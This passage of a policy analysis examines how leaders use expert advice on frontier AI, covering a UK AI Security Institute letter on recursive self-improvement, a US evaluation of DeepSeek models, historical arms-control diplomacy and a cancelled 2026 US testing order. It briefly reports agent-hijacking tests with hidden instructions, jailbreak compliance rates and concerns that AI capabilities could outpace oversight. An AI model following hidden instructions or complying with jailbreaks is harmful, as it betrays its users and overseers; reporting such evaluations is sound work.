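Shortly before Andy Burnham became prime minister in July, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reported that by September he was acknowledging "risks to national security" in the Commons, where MPs questioned him about an Anthropic researcher's warning of human extinction. In late November a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, to take services offline.

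On Saturday 28 November Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says he asked what they were seeing in their own research, how concerned they were about the pace of progress, and what governments should do. AISI's directors signed a letter to him dated the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). On Monday Burnham quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers, and had it published. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and a plan for the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027.

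The letter was mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. Inc. Russia gives the fullest account of the evidence. AISI used three years of its own research and data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. In August, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Each day, the average OpenAI researcher was managing agent work equivalent to almost six eight-hour days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet recorded a new model being developed fully autonomously.

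AISI argued that partial automation is already dangerous. If models write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other models to check the work, and mistakes those models miss may affect the next generation of models. The directors acknowledged that progress could be slowed by shortages of computing power and training data and by models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results, and that many of the figures were the developers' own estimates.

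Burnham's language was less cautious in some places than in others.

| Where the words appeared | What AISI or Burnham said | Uncertainty expressed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's letter, as Burnham read it to the committee | Capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them" | AISI believed this but remained "highly uncertain" |
| His office's summary | "It looks like we could be approaching a moment" when AI development involves little or no human input | "Looks like" and "could" |
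| His quotation in the same statement | The world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point" | None about the approach |
| His evidence, as news agencies quoted it | "We're at the tipping point" | AI "could" tip into causing significant harm |

The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham read AISI's caveat aloud and told the committee it was not "all doom". He was more careful than many politicians would have been. But his office left "highly uncertain" out of its statement, which other governments and journalists are more likely to read than a transcript. The Associated Press report that WSOC-TV ran as *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* softened the caveat to "though is not certain". ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* omitted it.

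The phrase "at the tipping point" is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the letter. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee* reports that AISI had warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after the process had begun. If so, nobody could say with confidence whether the world had reached that point. Burnham had a reason to sound certain, because he was trying to persuade other governments to act before there was proof.

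#### Did the calls replace AISI's advice?

The public record suggests that Burnham's calls with the executives supplemented AISI's work, although they came before the letter and he could have formed his view from them and then obtained the letter to support it. His office says that he drew on conversations with both AISI and the heads of the laboratories "over recent days", so the institute was advising him before it wrote the letter. He also told the committee what AISI had concluded and assigned it to draft standards for the G20. AISI continued to publish, releasing the Zero Energy result late on 1 December and saying there was no evidence that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow down, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

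The executives could also tell Burnham about training methods and internal models that AISI has no power to inspect. But AISI relies on developers for such information. Burnham heard from the head of Anthropic on Saturday, and the letter AISI sent him on Sunday relied partly on Anthropic's figures, so any agreement between the two was weaker confirmation than it may have seemed.

Amodei's proposals offer a little more evidence. On the day of the hearing he published an essay on his priorities for American legislation, which The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* summarises. He wanted the US government to have the power to halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily, and developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. Burnham's plan includes neither measure. It calls for human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent expert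 checks, and AI that serves the public and is kept from bad actors. These aims are close to the voluntary standards on monitoring, transparency and risk management that AISI was already preparing. The comparison is imperfect, because Amodei may have asked Burnham for something different in private, and Burnham's office did not publish the executives' answers.

#### What has become binding

By early December, the letter had led to no new legal duty on AI developers. The only bill Burnham's office named was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers had introduced a year earlier. It sets rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, adds data centres and managed IT providers, and would make them report serious attacks within 24 hours or face tougher fines. It does not regulate model development. It also does not yet cover government services such as the DWP's,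 so the government promised an amendment committing it to review whether to include them. The Prime Minister's Office also mentioned £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence, but that money was already in the Budget.

Most of the steps that took effect immediately were responses to the attack on the DWP. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation of its cause and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. He said the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools, though investigations were continuing.

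Critics wanted the government to go further. Ritchie points out that Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. The lack of legislation does not mean that Burnham ignored AISI's advice, because the letter was only days old and AISI itself was preparing voluntary standards. But he told MPs that waiting for the G20 summit in November 2027 would be too late, and a compact between governments is a slow way to create a rule that binds companies. It would also be weak without the United States, whose president has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

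AISI's work seems to have had a mostly conceptual effect here. AI was not a priority for the prime minister in the summer, but by the end of November he had put it at the top of his G20 agenda, and he used AISI's account of the problem to explain why. The letter alone can hardly have produced a Cabinet committee and a diplomatic programme overnight, so AISI's earlier conversations with him probably mattered more. The DWP attack was also pushing him the same way, as was a METR study published that autumn, which found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, notes that sceptics objected to Anthropic's heavy redactions in the public version and attributed much of the growth to spending on computing power.

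Dated documents could show whether the use was symbolic or instrumental. It was symbolic if Burnham's staff had agreed on the committee and the compact before AISI briefed him, and the staff then asked for a letter to present at the hearing. It was instrumental if AISI proposed either the committee or the compact and he accepted, or if AISI's draft standards become conditions that developers must meet.

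### Autumn 2025: CAISI and DeepSeek

The American case differs because the finding was welcome. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*, which compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. The best American model outperformed DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cyber tasks. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent will read. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents using American frontier models. Under a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist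 Party narratives four times as often as the American models.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that American AI "dominates" and that the report showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation supports a narrower claim, because it covered three models from one Chinese company, DeepSeek, and provides no evidence about French or Canadian ones. A company may also be sensible to buy a less capable model because it is cheap, if it protects its agents properly. CAISI found that one American model was 35 per cent cheaper on average for similar performance, but a company can also run DeepSeek's downloadable models on its own computers.

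Lutnick's Commerce Department had taken a position on DeepSeek long before the tests. Reuters reported in March 2025 that parts of the department had banned it from government devices. In July, President Trump's AI Action Plan made the export of American AI a national goal and directed CAISI to study Chinese models for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Eric Hartford, who develops open models, argued that the resulting report was politics presented as science and objected that it contained no evidence of backdoors or spying.

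His criticisms of the choice of subject and of Lutnick's conclusions are stronger than his criticism of the measurements. A government may reasonably ask whether a rival's popular models are safe to use, and a high jailbreak rate is useful information whoever asked for it. There is no public evidence that anyone at the department changed a result. But the choice of what to test can also serve a policy, especially if the evaluator publishes unflattering comparisons of foreign models and none of domestic ones.

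Lutnick used the evaluation symbolically. If officials later restricted DeepSeek, having left the decision open until they saw CAISI's results, that would be instrumental use as well. Drafts showing that CAISI dropped tests on which DeepSeek did well would point to politicisation. A buyer who chose another model because of the hijacking results would have used the same evaluation instrumentally, whatever Lutnick wanted from it.

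## Diplomacy in which leaders or envoys set expert advice aside

Governments have received findings about frontier AI for only about three years, which is too short a time to judge most of their responses. Diplomacy offers older cases with known results. In the six cases here, leaders weighed technical or intelligence advice against political aims or their own impressions of the other side. Several relied on direct dealing, in which a leader or envoy settles a matter personally with the other party, without the staff whose job is to assess it. Some were badly wrong, and others judged better than their advisers.

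### Munich, 1938

In September 1938 Hitler was threatening to invade Czechoslovakia over the Sudetenland, a border region where most people spoke German. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, had already tried mediation through Lord Runciman. Chamberlain told the Commons that by mid-August Runciman thought the Czech government and the Sudeten German party were too far apart to negotiate on their existing proposals (Hansard, 1938). Chamberlain decided to fly to Germany and talk to Hitler himself.

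Chamberlain had received warnings by then. In August Ewald von Kleist-Schmenzin, a conservative opponent of Hitler, came to London and told Robert Vansittart, the government's chief diplomatic adviser, that Hitler had decided on war and that only a firm British threat might stop him. Chamberlain read an account of the conversation, compared Kleist to the Jacobite exiles at the French court, and decided to discount much of it. Kleist was right about Hitler, although exiles and plotters do have a reason to exaggerate.

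Other advisers were more hopeful. On 6 September Henderson (1938), the ambassador in Berlin, put the odds of peace at about 50-50 and said he was inclined to expect peace. He wanted British newspapers to present Hitler as "an apostle of Peace". The military chiefs had warned in March that Britain and its allies could not stop Germany from overrunning the Czech lands. Chamberlain could therefore find expert support for a settlement.

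Neville Chamberlain met Hitler on 15 September 1938. When he landed at Heston airfield the next day, he said they had had a frank talk and that he was satisfied each now understood the other, according to the United Press Association's *Statement at Heston*. In private he described Hitler as "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word", a remark quoted in *Neville Chamberlain And Adolf Hitler settlement* (2021). Two weeks later at Munich, Britain, France, Germany and Italy agreed that Germany would annex the Sudetenland. In March 1939 Hitler occupied most of what remained of the Czech lands.

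Chamberlain's impression was wrong on the point Kleist had warned about. But it may not have decided the policy, because he had planned the visit before he met Hitler, and the military advice gave him another reason to avoid war. Critics have also blamed Horace Wilson, his closest civil service adviser, for controlling what reached him. The historian G. C. Peden replies that any prime minister needs officials to hold back some of the paperwork, and that calling Wilson the power behind the throne would require proof that he made policy or that Chamberlain always followed his advice.

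### The test-ban talks, 1958–59

In the nuclear test-ban talks, American leaders accepted a new technical finding, though doing so hurt them diplomatically. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its tests, which put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on how to monitor a ban before diplomats negotiated one. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that the question was political, but gave way.

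Experts from both sides met in Geneva that summer. Underground tests were their hardest problem, because small earthquakes shake the ground in much the same way. They accepted only one method for telling the two apart, based on the "first motion" of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every monitoring station, while an earthquake should first move it down at some of them. The experts had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, the American Rainier test.

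*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the network the experts recommended, with 160 to 170 stations on land and ten ships. Its British designer believed it would identify 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest. The Soviet side estimated that there would be 20 of these a year, and the Americans estimated 100. Diplomats started negotiating on this basis on 31 October.

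That month the United States had carried out more underground tests, in a series called Hardtack II. The strongest seismic signals were only about 60 per cent as large as scientists had expected from the earlier Rainier test, and the first motion was harder to read. Government seismologists concluded that the Geneva experts' statements about 5-kiloton explosions were closer to the truth for 20-kiloton explosions.

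#### A finding with several possible policies

James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, presented the data to senior officials on 30 December. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* shows that they handled the data carefully. James Fisk, who had led the American scientists in Geneva, told them that the new data were much more reliable than Rainier's, but that further tests could move the estimate in either direction. He added that the network would miss only somewhat more explosions than expected, and that the main problem was telling the explosions it did detect from earthquakes.

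The officials agreed they had to reopen the question with the Soviet Union. The American draft required inspection of every unidentified event above 5 kilotons and a fifth of the smaller ones, so the same wording now meant many more inspections on Soviet territory.

Killian's committee set out five possible policies: ban only tests in the atmosphere, improve the network, inspect more effectively, allow underground tests below a certain size, or have no treaty at all. The committee added that nobody could judge on technical grounds alone how well inspections would deter cheating.

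The agencies then drew different conclusions from the data. Bromley Smith summarised their positions in January 1959 in *Note From Smith to Gray*. The Defense Department wanted to ban only underground tests large enough to identify, roughly 20 kilotons. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, wanted to ban only atmospheric tests for the time being. The State Department hoped to keep a wider ban possible by improving the network. A panel of seismologists had already met on 6 and 7 January to look for improvements that would not require more staffed stations, according to the Office of the Historian's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*.

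#### The cost in Geneva

At the December meeting, Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, had insisted on telling the Soviet delegation about the findings before making them public, so that the announcement wouldn't look like a trick. James Wadsworth, the chief American negotiator, expected the Soviets to be suspicious at first but thought they would probably accept the data. He presented the findings in Geneva on 5 January. The Soviets refused for months to consider them, and Herter soon wrote that world opinion tended to see the American move as an attempt to prevent an agreement. In April Eisenhower proposed a ban that left out underground tests, and Khrushchev rejected it.

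Scientists from the two sides met again in November and December 1959. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, describes how they disagreed about the instruments, the statistics and which readings to count. Each side fitted its own formula for the seismic magnitude, M, of an explosion with a yield of Y kilotons:

- American: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

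For 20 kilotons these give nearly the same answer, 4.95 and 5.07. For 1 kiloton they give 3.65 and 4.2. This gap mattered a great deal because small earthquakes are so common. The Americans calculated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Soviets calculated 3,000, partly because they excluded some low readings.

Every scientist sided with his own country. Barth found no instruction to the Americans to emphasise disagreement, and no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved what they said. Among the Americans, Hans Bethe supported a test ban and Albert Latter opposed one, but both defended the theory that a country could cheat on a ban by setting off explosions in a huge cavity to muffle them. Even sincere experts can apparently divide along national lines when the data are inconclusive.

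The American estimate later proved much too pessimistic. Carl Romney, a government seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that each year between 100 and 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales put the true number at approximately zero, which became apparent by the early 1970s. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor a ban on underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. But the 1963 treaty had left out underground tests, partly because officials thought they were too hard to monitor, and countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades.

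This doesn't mean Eisenhower should have ignored the Hardtack data. They were the best evidence available, and if he had hidden them, any senator who found out would have had good reason to reject the treaty. The two sides also disagreed about inspections and a Soviet veto over them, so better seismology might not have been enough to secure a treaty. The episode led the government to spend far more on seismology, which helped correct the estimate, but too late for the negotiators.

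### SALT I, 1971–72

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union began in November 1969. Gerard Smith led the American delegation and Vladimir Semenov the Soviet one. The Soviet government wanted to limit only anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. President Nixon wanted to limit offensive missiles too, because the Soviet force was growing quickly.

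In January 1971 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, began negotiating the matter privately with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, through a back channel that bypassed the official delegation and its experts. Garrity and Mahan, who drew on Nixon's secret recordings for *Nixon and Arms Control*, report that Nixon and Kissinger kept this from Smith, the secretary of state and the secretary of defense. They were tired of leaks and believed that officials would accept too weak a deal. Nixon also had a low opinion of Smith and wanted the credit for himself.

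#### Two channels cross

The secrecy soon caused trouble. In May 1971 Semenov talked to Smith for five hours on a boat trip, and Smith came away thinking he had heard a new Soviet proposal. It closely resembled what Kissinger had secretly offered Dobrynin. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the episode includes the telephone call that followed, in which Kissinger complained to Dobrynin that Smith wanted to reply. Kissinger said he couldn't explain the problem to Smith because nobody knew about the back channel. Dobrynin answered that Semenov had no authority to propose anything and that Smith might have mistaken a hint for an offer. Smith could have helped settle which it was, but Kissinger couldn't discuss it openly with him.

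Kissinger told Smith about the back channel on 19 May, the day before Nixon announced a breakthrough. Smith took it well at the time. He later told the Boston broadcaster WGBH that he and the Soviets had already been discussing the same deal the previous October. He may be right, but in December 1970 the Soviet government formally proposed an agreement on ABM systems alone. If the wider deal was available in October, the offer does not seem to have lasted long.

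The announcement also left the timing of the two agreements unclear. Kissinger had wanted the Soviet letter to say that the two sides would conclude the defensive and offensive agreements "simultaneously". Dobrynin said this was already implied and consulting Moscow again would cause delay. Kissinger accepted his assurance and put the American understanding on record. Within days, the Soviet delegation said it would discuss offensive missiles only after the ABM agreement was complete. Kissinger had to spend the following week pressing Dobrynin about it.

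#### The submarine terms

The fiercest dispute was about missiles on submarines. Smith told WGBH that Kissinger had let Dobrynin know that the United States would accept a deal with or without them, which gave the Soviets little reason to concede anything. By April 1972 Kissinger was taking a harder line, telling Dobrynin that if the agreement left submarines out, the United States would need compensation elsewhere, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* for that month. He had also given Dobrynin a proposal on submarines that Smith had not put to the Soviet delegation.

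Under the final terms, the Soviet Union could have up to 62 modern submarines with 950 missile launchers, and the United States 44 with 710. The Soviets would have to scrap older launchers to go above an agreed starting number. On 17 May Kissinger (1972) forwarded Soviet instructions that counted 48 modern submarines in service or under construction. Four days later Kissinger (1972), in *Backchannel Message From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Smith that the real number was about 41 to 43. Starting from 48 instead of 42 meant the Soviets would have to scrap older launchers for only the last 14 submarines they built, rather than the last 20.

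In Moscow, Kissinger suggested several ways of counting that all led to 62 submarines and 950 missiles, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*. The remaining dispute concerned about 20 old diesel submarines with 60 short-range missiles. On 25 May, during the summit, Kissinger telephoned Smith in Helsinki for advice. Smith (1972) replied in *Backchannel Message From the Head of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Delegation* that he did not feel "sufficiently clued in" to give a firm answer. He advised Nixon to hold his position that night, but said the United States could leave the old boats out of the limits, on strict conditions, if the whole agreement depended on it.

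Smith then had second thoughts and sent another message, warning against giving the Soviets a "free ride". Kissinger was annoyed and pointed out that the boats had to surface to fire, that the Soviets could not modernise them, and that their missiles made up less than 3 per cent of the Soviet force. In return, the Soviets would lose 240 other launchers. He later attributed Smith's change of mind to frustration at being so far from the end of his own negotiation.

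The two disagreed less about the military substance than their tempers suggest. Smith told WGBH that the unequal numbers probably made little military difference, because American submarines were better. He objected mainly to how the numbers looked, and thought his delegation could have got somewhat better, though not perfect, terms. His complaint about the drafting is more serious. After the summit he asked the White House to write down exactly what the two sides had agreed on submarines, and he says it took five drafts to produce a version that made sense.

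Kissinger recalls in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that Nixon was not interested in the technical details of SALT. Kissinger had a small staff to analyse Soviet offers, but he was doing work that a whole delegation had spent over two years preparing for. He also made that delegation less useful, because Smith, who led it, could not give good advice about talks he knew so little about. The Office of the Historian says the two men's exchanges often showed miscommunication, "if not outright misunderstanding".

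The agreements were substantial. Smith recalled an intelligence estimate that the Soviet Union would have 12,000 defensive missiles by 1975. Under the ABM Treaty, as later amended, it had 100. Kissinger and Nixon also got the link they wanted between defensive and offensive limits. Nobody can tell whether the official delegation would have done as well on its own.

### Reagan and Gorbachev, 1985–88

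Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985, and President Reagan first met him in Geneva that November. American officials disagreed about what Gorbachev wanted. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, was among the sceptics. In a November 1987 memorandum, two weeks before Gorbachev visited Washington, Gates argued that the Soviet leadership was modernising the economy to strengthen the state, and that its main aims abroad had hardly changed.

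Reagan and George Shultz, his secretary of state, had come to a different view, partly through their own meetings with Soviet leaders. In September 1987 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told Shultz in private that Soviet troops would soon leave Afghanistan. Some in the intelligence agencies doubted it. The troops began to withdraw in May 1988 and had all left by February 1989. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men without asking for anything in return.

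Reagan read Gorbachev better than the analysts who expected little to change, but he was choosing between experts as much as overruling them. Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on his White House staff, had prepared him thoroughly for Geneva and believed that serious negotiation was possible. Some CIA analysts had also documented the economic trouble that was pushing Gorbachev towards reform.

Reagan also had better evidence of Gorbachev's sincerity than a friendly manner. In the December 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles, compared with 846 on the American side, and to let American inspectors into its bases. An insincere leader would have had a lot to lose from these terms. Reagan kept repeating a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", and specialists designed the inspections that allowed him to verify.

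Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated directly for two days at Reykjavik in October 1986 and came close to agreeing to eliminate all their nuclear weapons. The American military chiefs had not assessed what this would mean for the defence of Europe, and their chairman, Admiral William Crowe, later told Reagan that they were alarmed by his proposal to give up ballistic missiles. The talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on Reagan's planned space-based missile defence to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused.

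Reagan's faith in missile defence was less well founded than his judgement of Gorbachev. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society reported that it would take at least another decade of research to find out whether laser and particle-beam weapons could provide such a defence. Reagan could not settle that technical question by meeting Gorbachev.

### Iraq, 2002–03

In 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of strong aluminium tubes. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. The Energy Department, which employed the government's leading centrifuge specialists, thought this unlikely because the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick to be a sensible choice. Their dimensions also matched an artillery rocket that Iraq already made.

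Both views reached the White House. In October 2002 the agencies' joint estimate concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and most agencies considered the tubes strong evidence. The Energy Department dissented about the tubes but agreed on other grounds that the programme had restarted. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau rejected the broader nuclear case.

Officials left most of the disagreement out of their public statements. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, said in September 2002 that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". Colin Powell, the secretary of state, mentioned a difference of opinion in his February 2003 speech to the UN Security Council but sided with the CIA.

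By then, UN inspectors were back in Iraq and could examine the rocket factory. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence that the tubes were for anything except rockets, and no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Nine days later, Vice President Dick Cheney said ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion began on 20 March. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had most likely wanted the tubes for rockets.

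People often cite Iraq as a case of leaders ignoring intelligence. President Bush's defenders reply that his agencies misled him, because their main estimate was itself wrong. This is largely fair up to the end of 2002. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraqi weapons, and that political pressure had not changed their conclusions. But the commission had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. The Senate intelligence committee examined this in 2008 and found that officials' statements about a nuclear programme generally matched the agencies' estimates but failed to convey how much the agencies disagreed.

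The defence is weaker for March 2003, because the inspectors' report was newer than the estimate and the inspectors had direct access to the sites. Even an official who distrusted ElBaradei had reason to ask for a new nuclear estimate. This might not have prevented the war, since the administration had other arguments for it, including suspected chemical and biological weapons.

### North Korea, Russia and Iran since 2018

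President Trump met Kim Jong Un, the North Korean leader, in Singapore in June 2018. The next day Trump wrote that there was "no longer a Nuclear Threat" from North Korea. In January 2019 Dan Coats, then the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that North Korea was unlikely to give up all its nuclear weapons, because its leaders thought the weapons essential to their own survival. Trump replied that relations were the best they had ever been, that North Korea had stopped testing, and that there was a decent chance it would disarm.

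Coats's assessment has held up well. North Korea has not disarmed, and in 2022 it resumed long-range missile tests. However, Trump's contact with Kim coincided with a pause in nuclear and long-range missile tests, and Kim released three American prisoners. Trump also absorbed and used more intelligence than his public remarks suggested. At their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to close his main nuclear complex in return for relief from most sanctions. Trump refused, and said afterwards that the North Koreans had seemed surprised by how much the Americans knew about their other sites.

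In his second term, Trump gave much of his diplomacy to Steve Witkoff, a property developer and old friend. NBC News reported in May 2025 that Witkoff had met President Putin three times without an American interpreter, relying on the Kremlin's interpreters instead. That August, the German newspaper Bild reported that he had mistaken Putin's demand that Ukrainian troops withdraw from two regions for an offer to withdraw Russian troops. Bild relied on unnamed sources, but if its account is accurate, an experienced interpreter or a Russia specialist in the room would probably have caught the mistake.

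The White House told NBC that Witkoff followed security rules and coordinated with the State Department. Bloomberg later published a leaked call in which Witkoff advised a Kremlin aide on how Putin should approach Trump. Trump called this standard negotiation and said it was what "a dealmaker does". An envoy who speaks for the president can move faster than a delegation, and foreign leaders may tell him things they would not tell a diplomat.

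The Iranian talks are harder to judge. In April 2025 Witkoff suggested in an interview that Iran might keep enriching uranium to a low level, then wrote the next day that it must stop enriching altogether. Later that month Michael Anton of the State Department led a team of technical specialists to meet the Iranians. Press reports about further talks in early 2026 described Witkoff and Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law, negotiating without nuclear experts of their own. Military attacks on Iran cut short the negotiations in both years. The Iranians insisted on their right to enrich uranium, and including more physicists in the talks might not have changed that.

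Trump set aside his intelligence agencies' view of Iran in 2025. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, testified in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. In June, shortly before American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites, Trump was asked about her testimony. He said he did not care what she had said and that Iran was very close to having a weapon. The two statements were about slightly different things, since a country can be close to being able to build a weapon without having decided to build one.

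### What the six cases have in common

| Case | What the leader did | Who judged better |
|---|---|---|
| Munich | Trusted his impression of Hitler and discounted warnings | Those who warned him about Hitler |
| Test ban | Accepted new seismic data and changed position | The scientists were right to report a problem, but greatly overestimated it |
| SALT I | Bypassed the delegation | Disputed: the back channel secured the main terms, but left gaps in the details |
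| Gorbachev | Trusted his own reading over that of sceptical analysts | Reagan on Gorbachev, the physicists on missile defence |
| Iraq | Followed the majority of agencies and rejected the inspectors' report | The Energy Department on the tubes, the inspectors on the nuclear programme |
| North Korea | Claimed that the threat had ended | The agencies, so far |
| Russia and Iran | Sent an envoy who reportedly had few specialists with him | Too early to say |

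Direct contact was most useful for finding out whether the other side wanted a deal. Kissinger learned this from Dobrynin, and Shultz learned about Afghanistan from Shevardnadze before his own analysts believed it. Agencies that concentrate on counting weapons can easily miss a change in what the other side wants, which is consistent with Yarhi-Milo's work. But Chamberlain thought he was learning the same thing from Hitler, who gave him promises he could break without losing anything. Gorbachev backed his words with inspections, withdrawals and the destruction of missiles. A leader with a strong impression of a counterpart can look for actions like these and ask analysts to help find them.

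Leaders learned much less about technical facts from personal contact. Kissinger could not find out how many submarines the Soviets were building by talking to them, nor could Reagan find out whether a laser could destroy a missile. Personal contact could also hide disagreements, because two people who get on well may each leave with a different idea of what they agreed. This happened over the word "simultaneously" in 1971 and may have happened again with Witkoff in Moscow. Delegations are slow partly because they spend time finding such differences.

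The experts advising these leaders seldom agreed. Henderson and Vansittart gave Chamberlain opposite advice, Matlock and Gates disagreed about Gorbachev, and the CIA and the Energy Department disagreed about the tubes. None of these leaders could have decided what to do just by listening to the experts. It would have been more useful to ask which experts had the best evidence on the particular question, which for the tubes was the Energy Department because it knew about centrifuges.

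A good result is also weak evidence of a good decision. Eisenhower's officials handled the Hardtack data about as well as anyone could have, but the estimate still turned out wrong. Reagan took a considerable risk at Reykjavik and no harm came of it, partly because the talks broke down.

Six famous cases cannot show how often leaders are right to overrule their advisers. A list of only failures would be worse, because it would give the impression that they never are. People do reason from such lists. In early 1988, for example, a conservative group opposed to the missile treaty ran newspaper advertisements comparing Reagan to Chamberlain. The Senate approved the treaty that May by 93 votes to 5, and the Soviet Union destroyed the missiles covered by the treaty.

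## When leaders deal with developers directly

In May and June 2026, the American government made two major decisions about frontier models within about a day of private calls. In May, President Trump called off the signing of an order that would have set up voluntary testing. In June, the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models after Amazon's chief executive reportedly told officials about a weakness in one of them. The June call led to a restriction, although people usually suspect private contact of making governments more lenient.

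### 21 May: the order that Trump did not sign

The order would have asked developers to let federal agencies examine frontier models up to 90 days before public release, so that the agencies could test for dangerous capabilities and prepare defences. Mint, citing the Washington Post, reports that officials spent weeks on the draft, with substantial help from industry, and that the text ruled out any mandatory licence. Concern about Anthropic's Mythos model helped prompt the order.

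Earlier that week three officials briefed David Sacks on the draft. They were Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and Will Scharf, the White House staff secretary. Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told them he could accept the order but wanted a shorter access period.

Late on Wednesday 20 May Sacks began to object, and officials argued into the night about how burdensome the review would be. On Thursday morning he telephoned Trump. A senior White House official told Politico that Sacks had told no one he would call, including his own staff, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. The White House had already invited the heads of the largest technology companies to the ceremony, and some were on their way to Washington. Hours before the ceremony,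 they received an email calling it off. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like" the draft and thought it might have held back an industry important to the economy.

Accounts differ on whether any head of a developer influenced Trump. The Washington Post, citing three people, reported that Elon Musk of SpaceX and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also contacted him before the ceremony. Musk called this false, writing that he still didn't know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said Zuckerberg had also spoken to Trump only afterwards. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports both denials and contrasts the Post's version with one from Politico and others that centres on Sacks.

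Musk and Meta dispute only when the conversations took place, so White House phone records could settle the question. If their denials are true, the decisive caller was an investor and former official, and the episode is only partly a case of leaders dealing with developers. The companies also disagreed about the order. Chris Lehane, who lobbies for OpenAI, broadly supported it, while other companies wanted to cut the 90-day period to 14 days.

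Sacks argued that developers would feel obliged to get clearance whatever the order said, and that reviews could delay even small updates. He also warned that a later administration could use the system more harshly, and that delays would help China. Officials replied that the review did not cover minor updates and that the order would not bind a future president anyway. Some officials feared that, without a review, China could use newly released models to attack American infrastructure.

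Sacks objected to the drawbacks of a review, not to what evaluators had found about Mythos. Evaluators know little about how companies respond to a voluntary request from the White House, but they could have helped decide how long the access period should be. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks the best models can handle was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow by about 16 per cent during a 30-day wait and about 55 per cent during a 90-day wait. This is a reason to prefer the shorter period, but not to abandon the review. The accounts of that morning do not mention anyone asking for such an estimate.

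Twelve days after the cancellation, Trump signed an order that kept the plan's voluntary review but weakened it by shortening the access period to a maximum of 30 days. Sacks's call resembled the SALT back channel in that the officials who had written the draft did not know about the call and could not answer him.

### 9–12 June: the release and withdrawal of Fable 5

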